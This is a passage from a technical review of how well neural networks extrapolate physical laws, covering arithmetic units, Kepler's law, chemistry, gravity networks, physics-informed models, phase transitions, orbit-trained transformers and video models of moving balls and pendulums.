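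But much of the improvement came from giving the network fewer options, which is safe only if someone already knows a good deal about the law. The NMU cannot divide, and it has a penalty that favours the whole-number weights of simple arithmetic. The DMU starts with the correct input weights. When Madsen and Johansen restored the choice between addition and multiplication, the success rates of their improved units fell to 37% and 62%.

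These restrictions can also exclude the right answer. A penalty that pushes weights towards −1, 0 and 1 works against the exponent 0.5 of a square root. A single NALU layer can't express m1 m2 / r^2, because that requires a weight of −2 on log r. Two layers can, if the first passes on r twice and the second divides by both copies, but training has to find this arrangement. The NPU allows any exponent, but no longer favours whole numbers.

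Researchers who run the training many times must recognise a successful run without data from outside the training range, which is possible when the data are exact. In Schlör and colleagues' example, the error inside the range was 0.0006 for the network that failed to extrapolate and about 10^−13 for the one that succeeded. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would add about 0.01 to both errors and make them hard to tell apart. Weights close to whole numbers would still be a useful sign of success, but only for laws that require such weights.

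Restarts also take more computation when the unit is part of a larger network, as Mistry and colleagues point out. Correct answers do not guarantee the expected weights in such a network. Madsen and Johansen trained an image network together with an NMU to multiply handwritten digits. They found that the image network could represent a 9 as 81 and the NMU could give it a weight of 0.1, since 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. The same weight gives the right value for every digit d if the image network outputs 10d − 9. The answers were right even though the unit was not multiplying its inputs, and Madsen and Johansen had to add another penalty to prevent this.

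## Physical laws learned from measured quantities

### Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law relates the time T that a planet takes to orbit its star to the star's mass M and the size a of the orbit (half the longest diameter of the ellipse). With T in years, M in solar masses and a in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), it is

T = a^1.5 · M^(−0.5).

Taking logarithms gives log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M, which is linear in log a and log M. NALU's log path builds this step into a layer, whereas Aguilar and colleagues did it by hand. They used real planets from the NASA Exoplanet Archive, training models on 1,881 planets within 0.5 AU of their stars and testing them on 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 AU away. Around a star like the Sun, those distances correspond to orbital periods of up to 129 days in training and up to 89 years in testing.

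An MLP that received a and M as plain numbers had an error of 6.9% inside the training range and 79.0% outside it. When it received their logarithms instead, the errors were 4.4% and 60.9%. A straight-line fit to the same logarithms had errors of 4.2% and 3.8%, with exponents of 1.493 for a and −0.493 for M. The 0.007 error in the exponent of a changes the predicted period by less than 4%, even for an orbit 200 times larger.

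The MLP failed even with the right features because the distant planets were still outside its training range, the same reason as in the test on x^2. The largest log a is −0.69 in training and 3.0 in the test. The straight-line fit has only two slopes and an intercept, and the training planets determine all three. The MLP has about 264,000 weights, and many settings of them match the line up to 0.5 AU but diverge from it farther out. Training evidently produced one of those settings. If the network's output flattened and all its predicted periods were too short, the 60.9% error means they averaged 39% of the true periods.

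Aguilar and colleagues repeated the test with other choices of input, and with SINDy, which searches for a formula with few terms, and TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables. These are the percentage errors outside the training range:

| Inputs | Straight line | SINDy | MLP | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, M | 63.1 | 165.2 | 79.0 | 70.3 |
| a, log M | over 9,999 | 99.9 | 86.1 | 7,188 |
| log a | 21.2 | 107.9 | 75.0 | 48.9 |
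| log a, M | 14.1 | over 9,999 | 58.2 | 20.8 |
| log a, log M | 3.8 | 2.1 | 60.9 | 27.6 |

The MLP did badly with every set of inputs. SINDy was the most accurate model when given the right inputs, but it was useless when they were slightly wrong. Given log a and untransformed M, it kept five terms instead of two and fitted the training planets better than the straight line did (5.3% error against 7.6%), but its error on the distant planets was above 9,999%.

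The designers supplied most of the law by assuming that the period is a product of powers. Choosing the variables mattered less, because adding the star's radius and temperature raised the straight line's error only to 4.4%. Some of the law was also already in the catalogue, because astronomers usually measure a planet's period and then use Kepler's law to calculate the size of its orbit from the period and the star's mass. This doesn't affect the comparison between models, which all had the same data, but it makes the close match to the exponents 1.5 and −0.5 less impressive as a rediscovery.

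### Mass-action chemistry

The same pattern appeared in simulated chemistry, where the data had no noise at all. Two substances flow into a system, flow out again and react with each other. Under the law of mass action, the reaction rate is proportional to the product of their concentrations, so the first concentration changes at the rate

dx_1/dt = F − B x_1 − R x_1 x_2,

with inflow F = 0.5, outflow rate B = 0.1 and reaction rate R = 1. The equation for x_2 has the same form. Aguilar and colleagues trained models to predict these rates of change for concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2, then tested them on the rest of the square from 0 to 2.

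An MLP that received the two concentrations had an error of 0.5% inside the training range and 24.4% outside it. Adding the product x_1 x_2 as an input reduced the outside error only to 16.9%. The MLP still had to extrapolate, because the product runs from 0.16 to 1.44 in training but from 0 to 4 in the test. Linear regression on the same inputs had an error of 0.0% and recovered F, B and R to machine precision. The MLP's errors are lower here than for the planets, largely because the test points are much closer to the training range.

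Linear regression had to find only three numbers, because the designers had supplied every term of the equation. SINDy needed less help, since the designers gave it the plain concentrations and a library of polynomial terms that included the right ones, but left it to choose among them. It kept exactly three terms and extrapolated almost perfectly.

### Bodies that attract one another

In a system of several bodies, gravity gives body u the acceleration

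a_u = G Σ m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|^3,

where the sum runs over the other bodies v, with masses m_v and positions x_v. The cube in the denominator still gives an inverse-square law, because the numerator contains one factor of distance.

An ordinary MLP takes all the masses and positions as one long list and has to learn the attraction separately for each pair of places in that list. A graph neural network applies a single MLP to every pair of bodies, adds up the results for each body, and passes the sum through a second MLP. This design builds in three facts about gravity: the same rule holds for every pair, the influences on a body add up, and the order of the bodies doesn't matter. The network can also accept a different number of bodies. The pair MLP still has to learn how the attraction depends on mass and distance.

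Xu and colleagues tested such a network on simulated systems of three bodies, a central one of 100 kilograms and two others of at most 9 kilograms. The task was to predict each body's velocity one small time step later. In the 10,000 training examples, all bodies were at least 30 metres apart. One test set had distances of 1 to 20 metres, and another had the same range of distances as in training but twice the masses.

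The network did not extrapolate well to either shorter distances or larger masses. A body attracts 900 times as strongly at 1 metre as at 30 metres, and Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect a ReLU network to continue such a curve. Doubling the masses only doubles every acceleration, but because mass multiplies a nonlinear function of position, the pair MLP has to learn a product, which it can approximate only near its training data.

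Xu and colleagues then gave the network an extra input for each pair, m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|^3, and extrapolation improved greatly. They point out that this input adds no information, because the network already received the masses and positions, but it contains the whole law except for the constant G. The network only had to add these inputs, multiply the total by a constant and add the current velocity, all linear steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence for their hypothesis that networks extrapolate when only linear steps remain to be learned, but it doesn't show that a network can find the inverse-square law.

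Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2023) came closer to that in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a graph network on about thirty years of motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network had to infer the force law and the masses, but they built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), his third law (the forces between two bodies are equal and opposite), and the symmetry of space (moving or rotating the entire system doesn't change the physics). After training, they searched for short formulas that reproduced the pair MLP's output and found Newton's law of gravitation.

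The method still had to learn how the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them, which is the central part of the law. However, the gradient-trained network provided only a good approximation of this function over the distances found in the solar system. The extrapolation to other distances came from the formula search, which explicitly favored short expressions.

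### Mixtures of familiar forces

A network may also have to predict the combined effect of forces that appeared only separately in its training data. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (Pokel and Grewe, 2026) trained models on five-body systems in which only one kind of force acted: gravity, drag, a spring force or the Lorentz force on moving charges. It then tested how well the models predicted accelerations when two, three or four kinds acted at once, in systems of five, four or three bodies.

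All the models did well on single forces. The errors of an MLP, a graph network and a transformer rose substantially on mixtures of forces, and rose further with more forces or fewer bodies. The vector network, which Pokel and Grewe designed, stayed much more accurate. Each of its layers stores a library of small components instead of one fixed weight matrix. For every input, an iterative search selects a few components whose weighted sum best explains that input, and learning then changes only those.

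The single-force data are equally consistent with forces adding and with only the strongest force counting, so the assumption that forces add has to come from somewhere else. A layer that represents its inputs as sums of a few familiar parts is well suited to that assumption. The designers therefore built in a bias towards addition, which is how forces combine, although they supplied no force law.

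That bias is only part of the explanation. Pokel and Grewe also tested a model that had a separate subnetwork for each force and combined their contributions at test time, and the vector network outperformed it too. A likely reason is that the subnetworks lost accuracy at positions and velocities that arise only when forces are mixed. However, a transformer was better at reconstructing unseen combinations of simple curves, except when part of the curve was hidden, where the vector network led. The vector network's iterative search also makes it much slower than an ordinary network.

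### Energy-conserving networks

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built in a more general principle, the conservation of energy. Their network does not predict motion directly. It outputs a single number H, which plays the role of the energy, for any position q and momentum p, and the motion follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

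By the chain rule, H then changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. The learned energy therefore stays constant for any weights, apart from numerical integration error. This prevents the slow gain or loss of energy that ruins many long simulations.

A network can conserve the energy it has learned and still have learned the wrong energy. A weight on a spring has H = (q^2 + p^2)/2 in suitable units, which depends only on r, the distance of the point (q, p) from the origin. For any such H, the point travels round a circle with angular speed H'(r)/r, which is 1 at every r for the true energy. If a network learns H perfectly up to r = 1 and continues it in a straight line with slope 1, the predicted angular speed beyond that is 1/r. At r = 10 the predicted spring therefore oscillates ten times too slowly, even though the learned H is perfectly conserved. The designer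 has supplied Hamilton's equations, but the network still has to learn the energy function, which has the usual problems of extrapolation.

### Physics-informed networks

The loss of a physics-informed network includes a specific equation. For example, if a network f is learning a decaying quantity that obeys y' = −y, training penalises (f'(t) + f(t))^2 at many chosen times t, as well as any errors on measured values. The network can thus learn the solution from very few measurements.

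The penalty applies only at the chosen points. If they all lie between t = 0 and t = 1, any continuation beyond t = 1 has the same loss, as with ordinary data. Adding points up to t = 5 would determine the solution there, but the network would then be solving a known equation over a wider range rather than extrapolating.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, D'Amico-Wong and Qiu (2023) found that failures beyond the training range came from changes over time in the solution's frequencies. Rapid oscillations, which earlier work had blamed, did little harm by themselves. When the frequencies stayed much the same, the predictions remained close to the true solution beyond the training range.

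*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) presents NOVA, a system that uses the equation again at test time. NOVA trains a network on some of the equation's solutions, then freezes everything except the last layer. For each new problem, it directly calculates the last-layer weights that best satisfy the equation and the new starting conditions, without further training or new data.

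One test used two chemicals that spread and react to form patterns. The starting concentrations were random noise in training and regular geometric shapes in the test. NOVA's error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the errors of two purely data-driven networks grew by orders of magnitude. Across all its test problems, NOVA was 5 to 150 times more accurate than purely data-driven networks outside the training distribution. NOVA also selected among 200 network designs by how well they adapted to held-out problems, and the designs that adapted best were not those with the lowest training loss.

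NOVA received the complete equation, including its coefficients, for every test problem. The results show that a network can solve the equations of known laws quickly and robustly, but not whether it could have learned the equation from the solutions.

### Galaxies with the form of the potential built in

Networks extrapolate a gravitational field most accurately when they have very little of it left to learn. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Modeling Galactic Gravitational Potentials* (Myers, Starkman and Necib, 2026) reconstructs the field of a simulated Milky Way and its largest satellite galaxy, the Large Magellanic Cloud. The network predicts the gravitational potential φ, and the loss compares the resulting accelerations, a = −∇φ, with known ones. As in a Hamiltonian network, the predicted forces automatically conserve energy if the field does not change with time.

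The full potential is

φ(x) = φ_AB(x) + N(x) / n(x),

where φ_AB is a standard formula for the Milky Way, N is the network's output and n is a fixed scaling function that accounts for the way potentials fade with distance. The network also receives the position in coordinates that stay within fixed limits however far away the point is.

This arrangement largely solves the problem of large distances. As a point moves outwards in a given direction, the network's inputs approach fixed values, so N approaches a constant c. If n grows in proportion to the distance r, the correction falls off as c/r, as the potential of any finite mass does far away. If c is 2% too high, the correction is 2% too high at every large distance. Levelling off makes an MLP's predictions of x^2 or planetary periods wrong, but it gives the right answer here because the designers chose a quantity that does level off.

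With 4,096 training points, the average error in the acceleration was as low as 0.14%. Myers and colleagues also followed an orbit for a billion years, starting from the satellite galaxy's centre. In the reconstructed field, it strayed at most 1.0 kiloparsec (about 3,300 light years) from the true orbit, while it strayed by 20.6 kiloparsecs in a purely analytic model whose satellite was slightly misplaced and 2% wrong in one measure of its size. A time-dependent version trained on six snapshots had errors below 1% over a wide span of distances and times, both inside and outside the training range, though the errors were lower inside it.

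These tests used simulated accelerations without noise, and real measurements are far sparser. *Reconstructing Galactic Gravitational Potentials from Stellar Kinematics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a longer paper by the same three researchers, adds the built-in features one at a time. The researchers consider the version with the analytic formula the minimum for most realistic galaxies. Their simplest version, a network that knows only a = −∇φ, falls below that minimum. Astronomers have the formula and good reason to use it, but the success comes mostly from the formula and the scaling function rather than from what the network learned.

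### Across a phase transition

A phase transition, such as water freezing or iron losing its magnetism, is a sharp change in a material's behaviour at a critical point. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, found that simple models could extrapolate from data on one phase to the other in five cases where the change is continuous, while neural networks mostly could not.

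It is possible because the underlying quantity can be smooth even when its consequences are not. In Landau's theory of magnets, the free energy at temperature T and magnetization m is approximately

f = A (T − T_c) m^2 + B m^4,

with A and B positive, and the material settles at the m that minimises f. Above the critical temperature T_c, the minimum is at m = 0 and there is no magnetism. Below it, the first term is negative and two minima appear, at m^2 = A (T_c − T) / 2B. Nothing sudden happens to the formula. The coefficient of m^2 falls steadily as the material cools, and data from the warm side are enough to show that it is heading for zero and below.

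Wei and colleagues trained each model on one side of the transition and chose all its settings using only data from that side. They tested polynomials, an MLP, and Gaussian processes, which fit curves using an adjustable measure of similarity between inputs. The table gives the mean squared error on the other side, scaled so that always predicting that side's average would score 1.

| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | MLP |
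|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| Mixture of two substances | 0.0014 | 0.00000009 | 0.32 |
| Electron coupled to lattice vibrations | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.30 |
| Superconductor (laboratory data) | 0.038 | 0.0083 | 0.11 |
| Fluid heated from below | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.018 |

The MLP fitted the training side to numerical precision. Its scores on the other side were well below 1, so much of its prediction there was correct, but for the magnet and the mixture it missed the pair of minima that represents the new phase. Its estimates of the critical point were off by 11% to 34%, compared with at most 5% for the other two methods. Four other kinds of network, including a physics-informed one, also failed to recover the new phase.

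The heated fluid is an exception. The training data came from strong heating, where the fluid churns, and the test data came from weak heating, where the fluid is still and its temperature profile no longer depends on the heating. The tanh network levelled off outside its training data as usual, which was nearly correct here. But it located the transition between churning and still fluid less accurately than the other methods did.

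The designers assumed only that a low-degree polynomial would work, and built in nothing specific to magnets or superconductors. The magnet's exact law is such a polynomial, while for the other systems a polynomial is an approximation that physicists have reason to expect but can't guarantee. The same assumption would fail badly on a sine wave.

Restricting the class of models also lets one calculate in advance how much errors may grow. Wei and colleagues define the transfer coefficient as the mean squared error outside the training range divided by the mean squared error inside it. Suppose the training range is [−1, 1] and the error is always c x^2 for some constant c. The mean squared error is then c^2/5 over that range and 10,000 c^2 at x = 10, so the coefficient is 50,000 whatever c is. For a model with many fixed terms, the largest possible coefficient is an eigenvalue that depends only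 on the terms and the two ranges, so calculating it requires no measurements from the unseen phase.

The guarantee holds only if the model's error is a combination of its own terms, which is strictly true only for the magnet. The calculated limit still stayed above the observed coefficient in all five systems. The limit grew roughly as a power of the distance between the training data and the transition.

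## Sequence and video models of moving bodies

The networks in the previous section received masses, distances or concentrations as inputs. A sequence model receives only the past positions of some bodies and predicts the next ones, so it has to infer other relevant quantities, such as velocity or mass. A video model also has to infer the positions from pixels. Such models can train on enormous amounts of data without anyone choosing the variables, but they then have to learn the part of the law that a good choice of variables would have supplied.

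### Accurate orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them well. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to many problems that Kepler's did not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. The stars had 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and only its star's gravity acted on each planet. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and divided each coordinate's range, −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins. Each bin became a token, one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next token in a sequence, using any of the tokens before it.

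The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R^2 above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

The new systems came from the same distribution as the training systems, so these results show excellent interpolation. They don't show whether the transformer uses anything like Newton's laws, because many other procedures can continue a familiar kind of curve. To find out, Vafa and colleagues gave it new tasks.

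### The inductive bias probe

How a learner generalizes from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends entirely on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the transformer had learned to describe orbits by their state, it should readily learn other quantities that depend on the state. The inductive bias probe tests this in four steps.

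1. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets. Each paired 100 points from different orbits with the values of a random linear function of the state, which is a weighted sum of its components.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, meaning that they continued its training on the new task. This gave 100 prediction functions, m_1 to m_100.
3. They applied all 100 functions to the same new orbits. For any two inputs x and x', the average over k of (m_k(x) − m_k(x'))^2 is small if the fine-tuned models usually treat x and x' alike.
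4. They repeated the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state, and compared the two sets of distances.

If the transformer extrapolated from the state, it would make similar predictions for two inputs whenever the oracle did, and a plot of its distances against the oracle's would follow the diagonal. The actual plot was far from the diagonal, because the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

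The probe measures only whether the continuations depend on the state. It doesn't score accuracy on the new tasks, because 100 examples allow more than one reasonable continuation. This makes it a fairly forgiving test, and linear functions are about the easiest tasks for a model with a good internal description of the state.

Vafa and colleagues ran a version of the probe on the board game Othello, and the results suggest what such models learn instead. Transformers trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal moves. When fine-tuned on new tasks, however, they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Predicting the next move requires information about which moves are legal, but not about other differences between boards. Predicting a planet's next position may likewise require only a good way to continue the curve of its path.

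### One network and five force laws

In the second test, the transformer had to predict the gravitational force itself. Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 systems, each with a star and one planet, to predict the strength of the force.

They made this second task as easy as they reasonably could. The training data included two force values from every test system, so only the distance varied within a system. They also tested the transformer only at moments when the state closely resembled one in the training data. Finally, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas that fit data, to express the predicted force in terms of the true masses m1 and m2 and the distance r. They did this for five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call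 galaxies.

| Sample | Formula found, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas omit the distance. For comparison, an oracle given the true state predicted each force from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions found the correct law, m1 m2 / r^2, in all five samples.

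All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler interpretation is that no short formula describes the function, so the search returned a different, poorly fitting formula each time. On either interpretation, the transformer had not learned Newton's law.

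The data might explain part of the failure. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer could hardly infer it from the trajectories, whereas the oracle received it directly. The two force values from each test system only partly make up for this. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion reveals both masses. The results were nearly the same. Symbolic regression gave m1 / e^r, which correctly decreases with distance but is still the wrong law.

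They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, although their training data certainly covered gravity. The masses were constant within each system, so the models only had to find that the values were inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

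The graph network of Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues did lead to Newton's law, but its designers had built in several other laws of mechanics. The survey *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) cites the contrast as a reminder that models can make equally good predictions by different mechanisms.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the transformer failed because of a few design choices, and that changing them allows a fairly ordinary transformer to represent the force. The first was to divide the coordinates into 7,000 bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random before training. Neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together.

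Liu and colleagues examined the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. They tried to recover each bin's true coordinate from a weighted sum of its 768 numbers, but the best such sum had an R^2 of only about 0.86. When they used it to plot a circular orbit, the points formed a blurred cloud. A network needs accurate positions for two bodies to calculate the distance between them, and therefore the force.

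In smaller experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map followed the rule

1 − R^2 ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplied the map's error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. With 7,000 bins, however, further increases in data eventually brought little improvement.

The poor map is probably only part of the explanation. The same transformer predicted positions very accurately, so it must have used much information about where the bins were. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it may have stored some of that in a form that a weighted sum does not capture.

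Giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem, but small errors then accumulate when it predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes an input for the next. In one example, the predicted planet soon left its orbit. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large training sets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

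Even with these changes, the transformer did not clearly represent the force until Liu and colleagues shortened its context, the number of past positions it could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt^2 a(t),

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that the model knows how the acceleration depends on position.

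Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and then used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches some quantity. They probed for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation. These are the approximate R^2 values:

| Context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
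| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The long-context model apparently fits an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did, while the short-context model bases its predictions on the force. The long-context model predicts more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than a force calculated from two. Choosing the model with the lower test error would therefore mean choosing the one that represents the force less accurately.

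It is less clear how much the short-context result shows about learning laws. An accurate model given only two positions almost has to represent the force, because subtracting 2 r(t) − r(t − Δt) from its prediction leaves roughly Δt^2 a(t). The experiment was also easier than the original because every orbit was around a star of the same mass. If the mass varied, as it did for Vafa and colleagues, two positions would not be enough to determine how strongly the star pulls, and the model would need at least a third.

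The probes also do not show what happens outside the training range. In the training orbits, the planets were between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. A network can represent the force almost perfectly over those distances and still give a wrong value at 10 units, just as an MLP trained on x^2 fails outside its training range. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would generalise to radically new situations, but their main experiments do not test this.

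The idea is plausible for some changes, such as a collision that knocks a planet into a new orbit. The planet's earlier path would mislead a model that fits one ellipse to the whole history, while two positions after the collision would still be enough for a model that uses the force. There is less reason to expect the force model to do better on much larger orbits. No published experiment appears to have settled the question, although a simple test would be to train both models on small orbits and compare them on large ones.

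### Balls in simulated videos

Researchers can measure extrapolation in video if the scenes are simple enough. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this kind. (This is a different group from the Kang, Setlur and colleagues who studied the drift towards a constant.) Kang, Yue and colleagues trained diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains.

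Kang and colleagues used three kinds of scene: a ball moving at a constant velocity, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown horizontally and falling under gravity. The model received the first three frames of each video, which are enough to show how fast the balls are moving, and generated the remaining 29. The researchers then tracked the balls and compared their velocities with the correct ones.

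In training, the balls had speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. The out-of-range tests used speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6, radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, or speeds and radii that were both outside the training range.

For a ball at constant velocity, the best-trained model had an average error of 0.012 inside the training range and 0.427 outside it. The tracking method alone produced an error of 0.010, so the model's predictions inside the range were almost perfect. Larger models and more data lowered the errors inside the range but did not consistently lower them outside it. For example, a medium-sized model had errors outside the range of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

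The law in this scene is that velocity stays the same, so the task resembles the identity function, which the small networks of Trask and colleagues also failed to extrapolate. A lack of data explains neither failure well. It's harder here to separate the effects of the architecture from those of the training, because the model works on compressed images and doesn't receive velocity as an input. The compression was accurate enough, raising the measured error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105. In the collision scenes, Kang and colleagues also tried supplying the initial state as numbers or as text. Neither helped outside the training range, and the text made the errors considerably larger.

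The models sometimes also failed at speeds between those in the training videos. When the videos showed only speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, a ball that started at an intermediate speed tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two ranges, even though intermediate speeds lie inside the convex hull of the training data. With a narrower gap between the ranges, the models predicted most of the missing speeds correctly. In the collision scenes, they also predicted missing combinations of velocities well if training examples surrounded those combinations, but not if the combinations lay outside the hull.

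### Imitation and new combinations

Kang and colleagues argue that the models imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. They trained one model on videos of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. When the opening frames showed a slower ball moving right, the first model usually made it move too fast, and the second sometimes made it reverse direction.

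The suggested explanation is that the model treated a mirrored video as the closest match. But if similarity were measured by difference in velocity, a ball moving right at speed 1 would be closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The model must therefore be using some other measure of similarity, or be uncertain about the direction of slow balls. The experiment clearly shows that the training examples pull predictions towards them, but not exactly how.

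Other tests measured which features dominate the match. Given the opening frames of a blue ball, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned the ball into a square. It also turned red squares into balls, and these changes occurred in all 1,400 test cases. Similar comparisons showed that colour had priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. As with Marcus's even numbers, the model had learned a rule that fits the training data, where every blue object was a square, rather than the simpler rule that objects keep their shape.

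The models did much better at combining familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues tested this with scenes in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, and the researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges rated 67% of the model's videos of these new combinations as physically abnormal when it had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The rate was 24% for a smaller model trained on 60 combinations.

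Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the variety of the training scenes. The number of videos also rose from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. But the rate for familiar combinations was already 3% with the smallest training set, which suggests variety mattered more. The judges had to rely on a first impression, which is a much less demanding standard than measuring velocities.

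### Pendulums in pretrained models

Kang and colleagues trained their main models from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in the training data. They also fine-tuned one pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, on videos of the ball moving at constant velocity. Its error was 0.05 inside the training range and 0.91 outside it, worse than that of a model trained from scratch. Newer pretrained models have given better results on a different system. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six of them on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake.

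The models received the first frame and the motion of the ceiling, then generated 12 seconds of video in 2-second steps. Training used only an ordinary video-generation loss, with no term for physics. Before fine-tuning, none of the six models could produce a normal swing.

A real pendulum obeys, with θ as its angle from the vertical,

θ'' + 2ζω θ' + ω^2 sin θ = −(u''/L) cos θ,

where ω sets the natural frequency, ζ the damping, L the effective length and u the position of the support. Li and colleagues tested three consequences of this equation and of the rigid rod. For small swings, the lamp should respond most strongly when the ceiling shakes at its natural frequency. It should also stay on a circular arc, rising at both ends of its swing. Finally, large swings should take longer than small ones, because sin θ grows more slowly than θ. If θ_0 is the largest angle of the swing in radians,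 the period is approximately

T = T_0 (1 + θ_0^2 / 16),

where T_0 is the period of a very small swing. The exact period is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10.

All six models reproduced the resonance. When given the first 2 seconds of the true motion, five also kept the lamp close to the arc and lengthened the period of large swings. The lengthening was only roughly right, typically 0.6 to 1.3 times the correct amount, but it is still notable because the nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos. Most of the lengthening remained when Li and colleagues replaced the opening 2 seconds with a swing whose period did not depend on its size, so the models were not just copying the period from the opening.

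The models could also extrapolate to some extent. The training pendulums were 0.81 to 1.51 metres long, and the test pendulums were as short as 0.70 metres and as long as 1.76. Li and colleagues calculated the length that would produce each generated motion. For three of the models, including Wan, the most accurate, this length was always beyond the training range in the right direction, whereas a model that imitated the nearest example would have stayed at the edge of the range. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3%, although the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away.

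This was a much smaller step than the one Kang and colleagues tested. A pendulum 1.76 metres long has a period only 8% longer than one of 1.51 metres, whereas the fastest test ball moved 50% faster than any ball in training. The result is good evidence against pure imitation near the edge of the data, but it doesn't show that the models would be right for a pendulum of 10 metres.

Pretraining appears to have made the difference. Li and colleagues trained two other models on the same videos without a pretrained video generator. On validation cases, their error was about half of Wan's. Yet their calculated lengths were beyond the training range in the right direction in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. Given a scene with three lamps, the two models merged the lamps into a single object in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. All six pretrained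 models kept the lamps separate. As with the two orbit models, lower validation error did not mean better performance on new cases.

### Where generated motion still goes wrong

Some failures come from a wrong estimate of the state rather than a wrong law. A pendulum's future depends on both its angle and its velocity, but a single frame shows only the angle. When Li and colleagues gave the models one frame of a lamp at 60 degrees and no shaking, only Wan reproduced the slower large swings, and only in three of four sets of runs. Hunyuan, the second most accurate model on the main task, left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air. When given 2 seconds of true motion ending in the same position, it swung the lamp normally. A model whose video seems to lack gravity may therefore still be able to reproduce the pendulum's behaviour when given more information about the starting state.

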